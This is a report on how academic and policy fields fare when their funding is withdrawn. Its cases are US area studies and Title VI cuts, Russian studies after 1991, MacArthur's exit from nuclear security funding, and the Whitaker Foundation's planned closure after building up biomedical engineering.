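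The field's other funding sources are too small to make up the loss. In Foreign Exchanges' *The Decline and Fall of Area Studies*, a scholar of Islam in West Africa describes how his career depended on federal and foundation awards. Federal Title VI money paid for part of his master's degree, and two private bodies, the Social Science Research Council and the Wenner-Gren Foundation, paid for his fieldwork in Nigeria in 2011 and 2012. He says the Council has since almost completely abandoned area studies, and that the scholarly associations can afford only a tiny fraction of what the government spent. Students at rich universities can still get internal money for fieldwork, which leaves students elsewhere further behind.

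He also doubts that the federal government ever needed the expertise as much as the field's supporters claimed. Soon after finishing his fieldwork in Nigeria, he spent a year as the State Department's desk officer for the country and found that no senior official wanted his views. One person's year at the State Department is limited evidence, and the government did need linguists after 2001. But a government that sometimes needs translators and analysts may still see no reason to fund the whole field every year, and it can train many of its own staff at military and diplomatic language schools.

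### The money Congress restored in 2026

Early in 2026 Congress rejected the administration's proposal to abolish the international education programmes and, with support from both parties, gave them $85 million, the same as the year before. It also required the department to keep enough staff to run the programmes and to report on its progress every two weeks.

The department used little of this money as Congress had intended. It held no competition for language fellowships. In June it opened one for a new set of centres "aligned with areas of national need", which in effect reduced the existing domestic programmes to one. *How Trump's Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed* (Blake, 2026) reports that universities had 25 days to apply for about 50 grants. Education Week puts the total at roughly $10 million, about a sixth of what the two main programmes had been worth before the cancellations.

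On 25 September 2026, five days before the funds expired, the White House moved to cancel $70 million of the $85 million through a "pocket rescission". Higher Ed Dive's *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback* explains that a president may normally hold back money for 45 days while Congress considers whether to cancel it. If the request comes late enough in the financial year, the money expires before Congress has to decide. The White House budget office had never released most of the international education funds to the department.

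The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has twice called this tactic illegal, and Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's appropriations committee, has also called it illegal. But only the head of the accountability office can sue over it, according to Education Week, and that post has been filled temporarily since December 2025. The Supreme Court let the administration use the same tactic against foreign aid in 2025 without finally ruling on whether it was lawful, as CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress* reports.

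The $15 million outside the rescission would be enough to pay for the new centres, but at the end of September the department had not made clear whether it would award any grants. In 1972 the universities had needed only to persuade Congress and one influential adviser, but in 2026 most of the money did not reach them even though they had persuaded Congress again.

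## Soviet and Russian studies after the Cold War

Soviet studies depended on the Cold War more than any other branch of area studies did. Its American patrons supported it largely because the Soviet Union was a dangerous rival. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, federal research grants for the field kept rising until 1993, even though students were already giving up Russian. The early 1990s are therefore a rare case of a field losing its purpose before its funding.

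### The field before 1991

Carnegie Corporation of New York has supported Soviet and Russian studies since 1948, according to its *How Russian Studies Is Grappling with the War in Ukraine*, and Title VI helped pay for the field's university centres. Even so, the field was in some difficulty by the early 1980s. In 1983 a national committee complained that Russian enrolments had "dropped more precipitously than those in any other major modern language", according to SRAS's *Survey of Enrollments in Russian Language Classes in North American Higher Education*.

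Congress created a new research programme the same year, under Title VIII of a law authorising the State Department's budget. The statute capped funding at $5 million a year for 1984 and 1985 (Counsel Stack, *22 U.S.C. § 4508 (Allocation of funds)*). In March 1984, Palmer assured a colleague that officials were still working hard to find the money (*Status of the "Soviet-East European Research and Training Act of 1983"*, 1984). The department's intelligence bureau has run the programme since then, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Title VIII Fact Sheet* (2020).

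Title VIII paid for advanced research and language training, mostly through national organisations that chose the scholars. Its beneficiaries included Michael McFaul, who was the American ambassador in Moscow when the programme lost its funding (*McFaul Is Alumnus of Defunded Russia Studies Program*, The Moscow Times, 2013).

### Students, members and grants after 1991

The table has three series, all with gaps. The enrolments come from The Conversation's *Fewer U.S. college students are studying a foreign language*. The membership figures for the main scholarly association come from *Celebrating ASEEES*, by Rosenberg, a former president. The grants up to 1996 come from a federal table, *Federal on-budget funds for education, by level or other educational purpose*. That table has a State Department line for Russian, Eurasian and East European research and training, which is almost certainly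 Title VIII. The amounts for 1995 and 1996 are rounded and may be estimates. The last three grant figures come from King's *The Decline of International Studies* and Park's *Title VIII Funding Returns* (2015).

| Year | American students of Russian | Association members | Federal grants ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | – | – | 4.4 |
| 1990 | nearly 44,500 | 3,889 | 2.2 |
| 1991 | – | – | 6.4 |
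| 1992 | – | – | 9.1 |
| 1993 | – | – | 10.2 |
| 1994 | – | – | 7.8 |
| 1995 | under 25,000 | – | 3.0 |
| 1996 | – | – | 2.0 |
| 2001 | – | under 3,000 | – |
| 2012 | – | – | about 3.3 |
| 2013 | – | – | 0 |
| 2014 | – | – | 1.5 |
| 2016 | 20,353 | – | – |
| 2021 | 17,598 | – | – |

Russian courses lost more than 40 per cent of their students in five years. Enrolments in foreign languages as a whole were on a long upward trend until 2009, according to a Chronicle of Higher Education article quoted in Language Log's *Trends in Foreign Language enrollments*. French and German also lost students in the early 1990s, according to the Modern Language Association's censuses, but Russian enrolments fell much more steeply. The later decline in Russian was part of a general one. Between 2016 and 2021, enrolments fell by about 13 per cent in Russian and by 16.6 per cent in languages as a whole, according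 to SRAS's *Survey of Enrollments in Russian Language Classes, 2025* (2025).

Enrolments were also unusually high in 1990. They had been falling in 1983, so they must have recovered quickly in the late 1980s, probably because Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms were in the news. Part of the decline by 1995 was the end of this short boom, and it might have happened even if the Soviet Union had survived.

The number of people learning Russian also fell worldwide, from 74.6 million in the early 1990s to 38.2 million in 2018, according to an estimate by a research centre under Russia's education ministry. Outside the former Soviet republics, it fell from 20 million to little more than one million, as The Moscow Times' *Number of Russian Language Learners Worldwide Halved Since Soviet Collapse* (2019) reported. Much of this decline probably happened because schools in Eastern Europe stopped requiring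 Russian, which had nothing to do with American grants.

Federal research money more than doubled between 1989 and 1993. The end of the Cold War may at first have strengthened the case for funding, since the government now had to deal with 15 new countries, and Congress amended the programme's name in 1993 to include them. By 1996 spending had fallen by four-fifths. Cuts to the grants cannot explain why students began leaving, because enrolments were collapsing while the grants were at their highest.

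Private money is harder to trace. Foundation support for area studies as a whole had fallen substantially by the end of the 1990s. In *Celebrating ASEEES*, Choldin recalls that scholars were already worried in the mid-1990s that foundations would lose interest in the region. Some donors were instead paying for contact with the region. Choldin, a scholar of censorship, visited Russia 17 times from 1987 to the mid-1990s, with help from her university, the exchange organisation IREX and programmes financed by George Soros. Archives had opened, and Russian colleagues could join American research projects. This money helped scholars who already had posts, but it did not create new ones at American universities. Choldin gives no amounts, so it isn't clear how much of the money that universities lost went to the region instead.

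### A wider region and a new name

The American Association for the Advancement of Slavic Studies came close to failing. Its journal, *Slavic Review*, lost almost a fifth of its subscriptions between 1990 and 2001, and membership fell by nearly a quarter. When Rosenberg became president in 2002, even some of the association's staff doubted it would last. Its endowment of about $1.1 million could no longer cover its costs at a prudent rate of withdrawal, and Harvard, which housed its office, would not reduce the rent.

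The association's officers raised the membership fee and chose more attractive cities for the annual convention. They also let people propose single papers instead of requiring them to join a complete panel, which had been difficult for young scholars and for people working in Kyiv or Almaty. The change was controversial because some members feared it would lower standards. In 2010 the association moved to the University of Pittsburgh and became the Association for Slavic, East European, and Eurasian Studies. It later held meetings in Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

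The wider scope ended the decline but did not restore the old numbers. ASEEES reports about 3,000 members today, roughly as many as in 2001, and they now include people from East Asia, Australia and Europe.

In *The State of Russian Studies in the United States*, Gerber (2015) surveyed researchers who had recently worked on Russia and found that only 4 per cent had their highest degree in Russian or East European studies. Historians made up 37 per cent of the sample, specialists in Slavic languages and literature 26 per cent, and political scientists 14 per cent. The field had always depended on departments in these disciplines for jobs, so its future depended on whether they kept hiring Russia specialists.

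### The dispute in political science

Political scientists disagreed most about whether their field needed so many regional specialists. Those who wanted fewer thought the discipline should explain elections, wars and reforms wherever they occur. They argued that a scholar who studies only Russia can't tell which features of its politics are peculiar to Russia, and that a department with one vacancy may get more from somebody trained in statistics or mathematical models. The Soviet collapse strengthened their argument, because it abolished the institutions that specialists had spent their careers studying and hardly any specialists had predicted it. Rosenberg, a historian, admits that he used to tell students that no party leader was likely to succeed in changing the system.

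The case for regional expertise is that comparisons depend on the facts that go into them. A researcher who can't read Russian has to rely on translations and other people's data, and may not realise that an election result or survey answer means something different in Russia. A failed forecast is also a poor reason to prefer people who know less about the country, unless those people predicted better. The same argument applies to 2022, when most Russia specialists did not expect the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

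In principle, a student could learn both the country and the methods. Gerber tested whether learning both was making degrees longer and found no clear trend in any of the main disciplines. Social scientists who finished in the 2010s had studied Russian for an average of 3.8 years in graduate school, compared with 3.5 before 1990. But they had taken only 3.9 courses with substantial Russian content, compared with 7.4 in the 1990s and 5.6 before that. Training in new methods seems to have displaced courses on Russian history and politics, although the comparison with the 1990s exaggerates the loss.

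In practice, universities decided the matter through their hiring. Even Berkeley and Harvard, which scholars rated the two best places to study Russia, lost Russia specialists in political science. The area centres could do little to stop this because they do not control hiring.

### The end of Title VIII money in 2013

Title VIII received no funding for fiscal year 2013. King puts the saving at $3.3 million, which he compares to the price of two Tomahawk cruise missiles. According to Carnegie Moscow Center, the cut disrupted programmes at several national organisations that gave grants to individual scholars, including the Wilson Center and the American Council of Learned Societies. The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, reported that professors were worried about the future of graduate and undergraduate programmes.

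The timing was unlucky, since Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. The State Department announced a new competition in April 2015, but for only $1.5 million, less than half the 2012 budget. King attributes the programme's return to lobbying by universities and scholarly associations, though the crisis in Ukraine may have helped them.

Title VIII's budget was small compared with what universities already spent on scholars of Russia. Gerber counted 324 tenured or tenure-track scholars of Russia in language, history and social science departments at 36 universities. If each earned $100,000 a year, a cautious guess, their salaries would total about $32 million, roughly ten times the programme's budget. Losing Title VIII could cancel a summer of language study or a year in the archives, but could not by itself eliminate many of these posts.

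### The profession's survey of itself

The Carnegie Corporation paid for Gerber's survey because policymakers and journalists were claiming that American expertise on Russia had declined, and nobody had good figures. Gerber found that the field was still producing plenty of research and training new people, but that there was a crisis in the social sciences.

| Discipline | Permanent or tenure-track posts, 2015 | Doctorates since 2009/10 | Current doctoral students |
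|---|---|---|---|
| Slavic languages and literature | 161 | 127 | 218 |
| History | 69 | 66 | 116 |
| Political science | 50 | 35 | 57 |
| Anthropology, economics, sociology and geography | 44 | 26 | 33 |

Judging by these figures, there were more candidates than posts. If each post falls vacant once every 30 years, the 50 posts in political science need fewer than two new people a year, but the same universities were producing seven. At the same rate, the Slavic departments needed five or six and were producing 25. Other colleges, government agencies and think tanks hired some of the rest, but many graduates were struggling. Only 62 per cent of the Slavists who had earned doctorates in the 2000s had a permanent or tenure-track job, compared with almost 80 per cent of the historians. Gerber warned that people who had left research entirely were unlikely to answer his questions, so the true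 shares were probably lower.

More fellowships would therefore have produced more graduates without creating jobs for them. Gerber recommended that private donors create positions for Russia specialists in social science departments. He also wanted area centres to have money to influence hiring. His survey came too soon after the 2013 cut to measure its effect on doctorates, because most students who lost grants that year would have finished after it.

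### The wars of 2014 and 2022

After 2014 the American government had an obvious need to understand Russia, but universities' capacity to study it continued to shrink. *The State of Russian Studies in the United States* (Gerber and Zaslavsky, 2023) repeated the survey in late 2022. Many fewer universities replied, so the totals are not comparable, but those that answered both times had fewer Russia specialists on their faculties and fewer doctoral students working on Russia. Scholars were also publishing less on the country and briefing policymakers less often. But research grants held steady, and almost three-quarters of active researchers had one, most commonly from the federal government.

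Researchers were making fewer and shorter visits to Russia even before February 2022. The Russian government had restricted academic freedom, relations between the two countries had worsened, and the pandemic had then stopped travel.

The full-scale invasion cut off most of what remained. American scholars could no longer work in Russian archives, run reliable surveys or do fieldwork. Of the eight exchange programmes that gave details in the 2022 survey, six closed within weeks. When Gerber and Zaslavsky asked scholars how the war had affected research on Russia in their discipline, 89 per cent answered "very negative".

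The war increased demand for part of the field. Every centre in the survey held more events about Ukraine, and enrolments in Ukrainian more than doubled in a year, though from a small base. Enrolments in Russian fell by about 7 per cent. Many scholars also argued that the field had focused too much on Moscow and neglected Russia's minorities and neighbours. Their colleagues mostly agreed, but about half would support spending more on other peoples only if it did not reduce funding for the study of Russia. The war in effect reopened the question of what the field was about, which the change of name in 2010 had only partly answered.

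Federal support weakened again in 2025, although the war continued. In February Indiana University ended its Title VIII fellowships after a directive from the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The university cited "alignment with Agency priorities and national interest", according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Title VIII fellowship program terminated after State Department directive* (2025). The newspaper linked the decision to the administration's shift of attention from Europe to China. OMB's *Program for Study of Eastern Europe and the Independent States*, an entry in the federal government's public list of programmes, still described Title VIII late that year, but it does not show that anyone was receiving money.

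The cancellation of Title VI grants that September cost the field much more. Magdó estimates that 13 centres for the region lost over $3.3 million, and that about 220 students a year would have received $4 million through the region's 14 fellowship programmes. The cut applied to every region, so it was not a judgement about Russia. By March 2026 Indiana had to choose which of the region's languages to keep teaching.

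### Lost money and lost demand

Loss of demand best explains the field's decline in the first decade after the Cold War. Students gave up Russian while federal research money was increasing, and members left the association, which depended mainly on their fees and on journal subscriptions. With fewer students, deans also had less reason to replace professors who retired. It is harder to say whether falling enrolments caused the loss of posts in political science, because the discipline was also turning away from regional specialists for separate reasons.

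Funding cuts caused narrower but more sudden damage. In 2013 and 2025, particular fellowships and research programmes stopped, although the need for them had not fallen. The effects depended on where a scholar worked. Columbia's Harriman Institute and Harvard's Davis Center have large endowments that protect them from changes in federal funding, while public universities have also had to cope with shrinking state support.

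Neither a lack of funding nor a lack of students explains the damage to the field after February 2022, because even scholars with ample grants and full classes could not visit Russian archives.

After 2014 the US government had more reason to study Russia than at any time since 1991, but the field kept shrinking. When a new threat appears, the case for supporting a field can return much faster than the field can recover.

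### How long expertise takes to rebuild

Historians, Slavists and social scientists studying Russia who earned doctorates in the 2010s took an average of 7.2 to 7.5 years. A student who began in autumn 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, would have finished in about 2021 or 2022, as the country was closing to foreign researchers. One who began in autumn 2022 can expect to finish in 2029 or 2030, probably without having worked in Russia. Finding a permanent job may take several more years. Only about a third of the historians who earned doctorates between 2010 and early 2015 had a permanent job when Gerber surveyed them. Rebuilding academic expertise therefore takes about a decade, even if funding arrives immediately and lasts.

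The field may have fewer young people to train. SRAS expects the number of students going from American high schools to colleges to shrink for at least two decades.

Some kinds of expertise can return faster. Before 2015, universities awarded about 115 master's degrees a year in Russian and East European studies, and those graduates can bring some knowledge of the region and its languages to government jobs. Established scholars can also return to studying Russia, but they have mostly moved away from it. Nearly 30 per cent of the researchers with doctorates whom Gerber surveyed devoted a smaller share of their work to Russia than they had as students, while only about 11 per cent devoted a larger share.

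The quickest source of new expertise is the many Russian scholars who left Russia after the invasion. They already have the language, training and experience that an American student would need a decade to acquire. Western universities gave many temporary positions, but Gerber and Zaslavsky warned in 2023 that much of this support would soon run out, and that scholars who could not find another academic post would probably leave research.

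## The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, the largest private funder of work to prevent nuclear war, announced in February 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear security in 2023. It gave the field about $460 million over three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. MacArthur could have afforded to stay, unlike a foundation that closes after spending its endowment, and it did not claim that the danger of nuclear war had passed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine increased that danger after the foundation had decided to leave.

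People who work in nuclear security look for ways to prevent nuclear war, limit the spread of nuclear weapons and secure the materials used to make them. Most work in think tanks, advocacy groups and a few university centres, so they have less job security than the tenured professors who study Russia.

### MacArthur's share of the money

Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) found that MacArthur gave about $15 million of the roughly $47 million that private donors gave each year between 2014 and 2020. Toma used the database of the Peace and Security Funders Group, a foundation association she had worked for. On these figures, MacArthur provided 32 per cent of the total, and the other donors would have had to give 47 per cent more to replace it. The Carnegie Corporation was another very large funder, but some smaller organisations had few major donors besides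 MacArthur.

The yearly figures behind the average vary widely. The totals in the table come from a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, whose source was the same association's funding map. The last column compares them with MacArthur's average of $15 million because the foundation's actual giving varied.

| Year | Private funding ($ millions) | $15 million as a share |
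|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 | 33% |
| 2017 | 72.9 | 21% |
| 2018 | 83.7 | 18% |
| 2019 | 49.8 | 30% |
| 2020 | 33.5 | 45% |
| 2021 | 27.2 | – |

Funding fell by 60 per cent between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur announced its exit. Some of the fall may reflect how the database counts multi-year grants, or late reporting by donors. But the number of funders had been shrinking for decades. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count by Mitchel Wallerstein, a former MacArthur vice president, of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation was among the funders that left in the following decade.

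### The goal and the evaluation

In 2015 MacArthur narrowed its giving to a few "big bets", large programmes with a time limit and a midpoint review, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Through its nuclear bet, MacArthur wanted governments everywhere to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate their stockpiles. It hoped for a stronger system of treaties and norms by 2025 and a global agreement on the materials by 2030.

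The foundation chose this goal while Barack Obama was president and many countries were giving up such material. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, the foundation spent more on defending existing agreements but kept the same approach and expected the same results.

MacArthur hired a consulting firm, ORS Impact, to assess the programme. In *Nuclear Challenges*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) examined 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organisations. They found that grantees had supplied credible research to congressional staff and kept rival countries talking through unofficial meetings. They also linked grantees' work to several decisions, including the closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and federal funding to study whether submarines could run on uranium unsuitable for weapons. They described most of the progress on treaties and norms as "palliative", meaning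 it slowed a decline without reversing it.

The evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" to a stable system by 2025 unless political conditions improved and MacArthur changed its strategy. Their possible explanations for the limited progress included a hostile political environment, gaps in the strategy's logic and data too weak to show the programme's effects. They also identified work worth doing, such as planning for the risks of new reactor designs. Their findings justified revising the goal but did not show that the grants were useless.

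In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, MacArthur gave the lack of a "line of sight" as its reason for leaving. It made the decision at the end of 2020, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, and announced it the following February. Persbo and Seyle date the announcement to July 2021, probably because Politico's report brought it to wider attention then.

### The final grants

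MacArthur set aside about $30 million for a three-year "capstone" that paid for 52 final grants, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Together, these grants equalled two years of MacArthur's earlier giving.

| Aim | Grants ($ millions) | Grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible support for the field's main organisations | 12.8 | 10 |
| Bringing in new people and organisations | 5.5 | 13 |
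| New thinking about nuclear deterrence | 4.3 | 5 |
| Security risks of expanding nuclear power | 3.1 | 5 |

The flexible support was the most useful preparation for an exit, since the ten organisations could spend it on fundraising or on salaries while they looked for other donors. Half of the $25.7 million went to work that would need further support after MacArthur left. The evaluators acknowledged that two years was also a short time to produce serious research on deterrence. MacArthur had paid to recruit newcomers just as the money to employ them was running out. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

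Drawing on the exit, MacArthur's staff advised other foundations to make a concrete plan for ending a programme when they start it, and to tell grantees clearly about the plan. MacArthur had ended its nuclear security programme earlier than it originally planned.

### What happened to the grantees

MacArthur's exit threatened a quarter of the income of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group with 11.5 full-time staff. The group's appeal to its donors, *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, reports that it received $400,000 from MacArthur on a yearly budget of $1.6 million. Another long-standing grantee, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, published an urgent message to its supporters the same summer, Tierney's *'A big blow'* (2021).

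The capstone evaluators interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Nearly half of the ten main organisations had found some replacement money. Most of the ten, including some with replacement money, doubted they could carry on as before. A couple thought they or the field were in crisis, and a couple were confident. These answers are only a rough guide, because "some" could mean a small fraction of the lost grant, and the interviews ended within seven months of the end of 2023.

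MacArthur's summary does not name any organisation that closed, or say how many jobs or university fellowships disappeared. Toma had predicted with very high confidence a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The departures of recent recruits fit her prediction, but they are too few and too vaguely described to confirm it. She also reported in June 2022 that two advocacy groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, would soon merge. The merger is weak evidence of harm, because MacArthur was still paying out the capstone at the time and Toma presented the groups as innovators rather than casualties.

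MacArthur was also ending programmes outside nuclear security. In Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*, grantees from several fields praised the foundation's staff for guiding them through the exits and helping them find other funding. Those interviewed thought the nuclear field faced the most serious difficulties because it had so few other funders.

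### Who replaced the money

In 2022 Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after the capstone, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million. Longview makes grants and advises donors on catastrophic risks, and had hired Carl Robichaud, who previously ran the Carnegie Corporation's nuclear grantmaking. But in 2023 Longview's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to allocate, or 3 per cent of MacArthur's former yearly giving, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*. The post also reports that Open Philanthropy did not step in, having raised its standard for grants and chosen to concentrate on AI safety and biosecurity.

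In 2025 the Carnegie Corporation, by then the largest private funder in the field, organised a funding consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The initial commitment was up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). Nearly 500 applicants responded to the first call for proposals. In January 2026 the consortium awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). The promising proposals alone had asked for over $68 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

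If the consortium spends its $10.2 million over two years, it will provide $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give. Carnegie was already a major funder, so its contribution may not be new money. Without it, the consortium would provide $3.1 million a year, or about a fifth. The consortium therefore filled an estimated fifth to a third of the gap by 2026. The full share could be higher, because its members also make grants separately.

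Other donors may have replaced a much higher share of MacArthur's money, judging by a rough total for the field. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts private funding in 2026 at about $45 million a year worldwide. Donors other than MacArthur gave about $32 million before the exit, so by these figures they had replaced $13 million of the $15 million lost. But Longview doesn't explain how it reached its figure, and it believes the field never fully replaced MacArthur's money. American prices have also risen by roughly a third since 2017, so $45 million now buys about what $34 million did then, which means the other donors had barely increased their giving in real terms.

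The new money was also narrower in purpose. Each of the consortium's first 12 grants, which ranged from $190,000 to $680,000, was for a particular project, and three concerned nuclear risks in outer space. MIT, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Wisconsin–Madison together received almost $1.5 million for defined research projects rather than general fellowship programmes. The Arms Control Association was not among the recipients. The Rockefeller Foundation had made a similar shift from general support to projects in the 1930s.

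Governments are unlikely to replace MacArthur's funding. When foundations left the field in the early 2000s, many organisations turned to public grants, but Persbo and Seyle report that these shrank too. The US government spends about $2.3 billion a year on arms control, safeguards and related civilian work, according to Longview, and the White House has proposed cuts. Officials also have little reason to pay outsiders to criticise their weapons policy.

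### The case for leaving and the grantees' objection

MacArthur argued that it had set itself a deadline and a measurable goal, and an independent evaluation had found it unlikely to meet either. Money that can't achieve its purpose in one field may do more good in another. Later events supported the foundation's forecast. The stronger system it wanted by 2025 never appeared. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor under negotiation, and China is adding roughly 100 warheads a year.

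The grantees objected that the danger was growing and that few others would pay for their work. Krepon argued in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that arms control could not succeed without philanthropy. Wallerstein, who had once run MacArthur's international programmes, said he was "shocked and saddened". Persbo and Seyle, writing four years later, complained that the foundation had stopped altogether instead of adjusting its objectives. Most of these critics had worked in the field or depended on it for funding, but they were right about the danger and the shortage of donors. In 2022 Toma correctly predicted that New START would expire without a replacement.

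Both sides therefore forecast events fairly well. They disagreed about whether slowing a decline was worth $15 million a year. A foundation that wants to eliminate weapons material can reasonably call a slower decline a failure. But if the aim is to keep experts employed and rival governments in contact until those governments are ready to negotiate, the work is most needed when relations are bad, and a funder can't expect visible victories.

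Nobody has shown that MacArthur's exit made arms control worse. Russia invaded Ukraine while the foundation was still paying its grantees, and governments decide whether treaties survive. The field's main loss was its capacity to offer advice and maintain contacts in the future.

MacArthur's timing is harder to defend. The evaluators finished their report before the 2020 presidential election, which they listed as a major uncertainty. Joe Biden won, and in February 2021, the month MacArthur announced its exit, the United States and Russia extended New START for five years. MacArthur welcomed the change of president in its *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*. It could have dropped the goal of eliminating weapons material and continued to support the main organisations. The flexible grants in the capstone cost about $4.3 million a year, less than a third of the programme's previous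 cost.

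## Planned closures in biomedical engineering and law and economics

MacArthur left nuclear security earlier than planned, but two other foundations spent down their endowments and closed on schedules they had followed for years. The Whitaker Foundation, which built up biomedical engineering in American universities, closed in June 2006. The John M. Olin Foundation, the best-known private backer of law and economics, closed in late 2005. Biomedical engineering kept growing afterwards, but the outcome in law and economics is less clear.

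### Why Whitaker chose to spend quickly

Biomedical engineers apply engineering to medicine, for example by designing heart pumps, scanners and artificial tissue. Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who made his fortune in electrical connectors, created the Whitaker Foundation through his will in 1975. He asked it to spend all its assets within 40 years but did not require this, according to Duke University's *Whitaker Foundation and Helen F. Whitaker Fund (1975–2006)*. His daughter, Ruth Whitaker Holmes, recalled that he disliked bureaucracy and did not want his name on an institution that might depart from his wishes.

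The foundation's governing committee, chaired by Holmes, first seriously discussed closing in 1990. Bloom (2005) reports in *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* that the committee chose 2006 as the closing date in 1991. It also had a practical reason, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and the National Science Foundation had been turning down requests for bioengineering research. Holmes's husband, who later chaired the board, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the only answer was "massive spending" (*Engineering a Foundation’s Demise*, 2006).

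A closing date makes such spending possible. A foundation that intends to last typically pays out about 5 per cent of its assets a year, or $5 million on an endowment of $100 million. If it instead exhausts that endowment in 15 equal yearly payments, it can pay $11.7 million a year at an 8 per cent return, or $17.1 million at 15 per cent. Helped by the stock market boom of the 1990s, Whitaker's yearly giving rose from $14 million to between $60 million and $70 million, according to *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing* in The Scientist.

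A foundation that uses this method also risks a fall in the market shortly before it closes, when it has promised money for several years ahead. Whitaker therefore moved its assets gradually into corporate bonds and then US Treasury bonds. It had once expected to spend nearly $1 billion on biomedical engineering. It gave $825 million for all purposes by the Chronicle's count, or about $800 million according to Duke University.

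### Departments as a condition of the grant

Whitaker gave research grants to about 1,500 young faculty members and fellowships to about 400 graduate students. Its largest awards went to universities. The Leadership Awards, which began in the late 1990s, required a university to put its new department inside the engineering school and develop a full undergraduate curriculum, according to *BME 2.0* (Miller, Brightman and colleagues, 2023). The foundation was thus paying for departments where students could take a degree and the university had courses to staff, which cybernetics never had.

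The Whitaker Foundation also expected universities to match its money, or come close. Boston University added $18 million to a five-year, $14 million Whitaker grant and planned to hire a dozen new faculty members (Boston University, 2001). The University of Pennsylvania committed $42.8 million alongside another $14 million grant, according to Penn Today's *Whitaker Foundation Announces $14 Million Grants To Support Research, Education*, and planned seven new posts. A university that has spent three times as much as the foundation on new buildings and professors has good reason to keep the department open after the grant ends.

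The number of biomedical engineering departments rose from 22 in the early 1990s to about 80, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence*. Whitaker funded only some of them. Purdue University's *Purdue BME Receives Special $5M Award from Whitaker Foundation* (2003) credits Whitaker's awards with enabling 38 universities to establish departments, while The Chronicle of Philanthropy and the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation* give 30. Duke's figure of more than 75 is probably the total number of departments in existence, not the number Whitaker funded.

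On these counts, between 20 and 28 of the 58 additional departments opened without a Whitaker award to establish them. Peter Katona, the foundation's last president, called this a spillover, because its grants encouraged other universities to start departments. But some of those universities may have started them because students wanted the subject.

### The federal institute of 2000

Congress created the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, part of NIH, in December 2000. Miller and colleagues think Whitaker's influence on the discipline probably led to it. Chien (2004), in *The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering*, gives radiologists at least as large a role. Chien, a bioengineer at the University of California, San Diego, led the engineers' main lobbying body in 1999 and 2000, so he had no obvious reason to play down the engineers' role.

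The radiologists formed an alliance in 1995, mainly to get an NIH institute for imaging. A congressman introduced bills for one in 1996 and 1997, but both failed. The engineers had their own organisation, the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering, which Whitaker supported. In 1999 it joined the radiologists in backing a bill that covered both subjects.

NIH did not want another institute, so it offered a coordinating office with a budget of about $2 million, no power to make grants and a planned life of ten years. Congress passed the joint bill anyway, and President Bill Clinton signed it on 29 December, two days before it would have lapsed. Whitaker had helped the engineers organise, but they also needed an ally that wanted the institute for its own reasons.

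The new institute had $111.7 million in 2002 and $278.2 million in 2003. Much of this was existing money that NIH moved from its other institutes, with $67 million in grants and funds transferred in the first year and another $150 million later. If both transfers were permanent and in place by 2003, about $61 million of that year's budget was new. Whitaker spent $62 million on biomedical engineering that year, according to *BME education after Whitaker*, a slide presentation from about 2004. The similarity between the two amounts means less than it seems to, because radiologists also had a claim on the new money.

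NIH's older institutes were more important than the new one, which made only about 15 per cent of NIH's grants in imaging and bioengineering in 2004. If that share is by value, NIH as a whole was spending well over $1 billion a year on the two subjects, many times Whitaker's budget. Whitaker was the field's main funder when it decided to close, but by the time it closed it probably no longer was, at least for research.

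### Whitaker's last years

Whitaker began talking to possible successors in the mid-1990s, about ten years before it closed. Two of them, the Wallace H. Coulter Foundation and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, later made grants for bioengineering research. Coulter and Whitaker together gave the field over $1 billion, according to *Biomedical Engineering Professional Skills Development*, which suggests that Coulter gave at least $175 million. Coulter's grants helped researchers turn laboratory findings into products, so they did not directly replace what Whitaker had funded.

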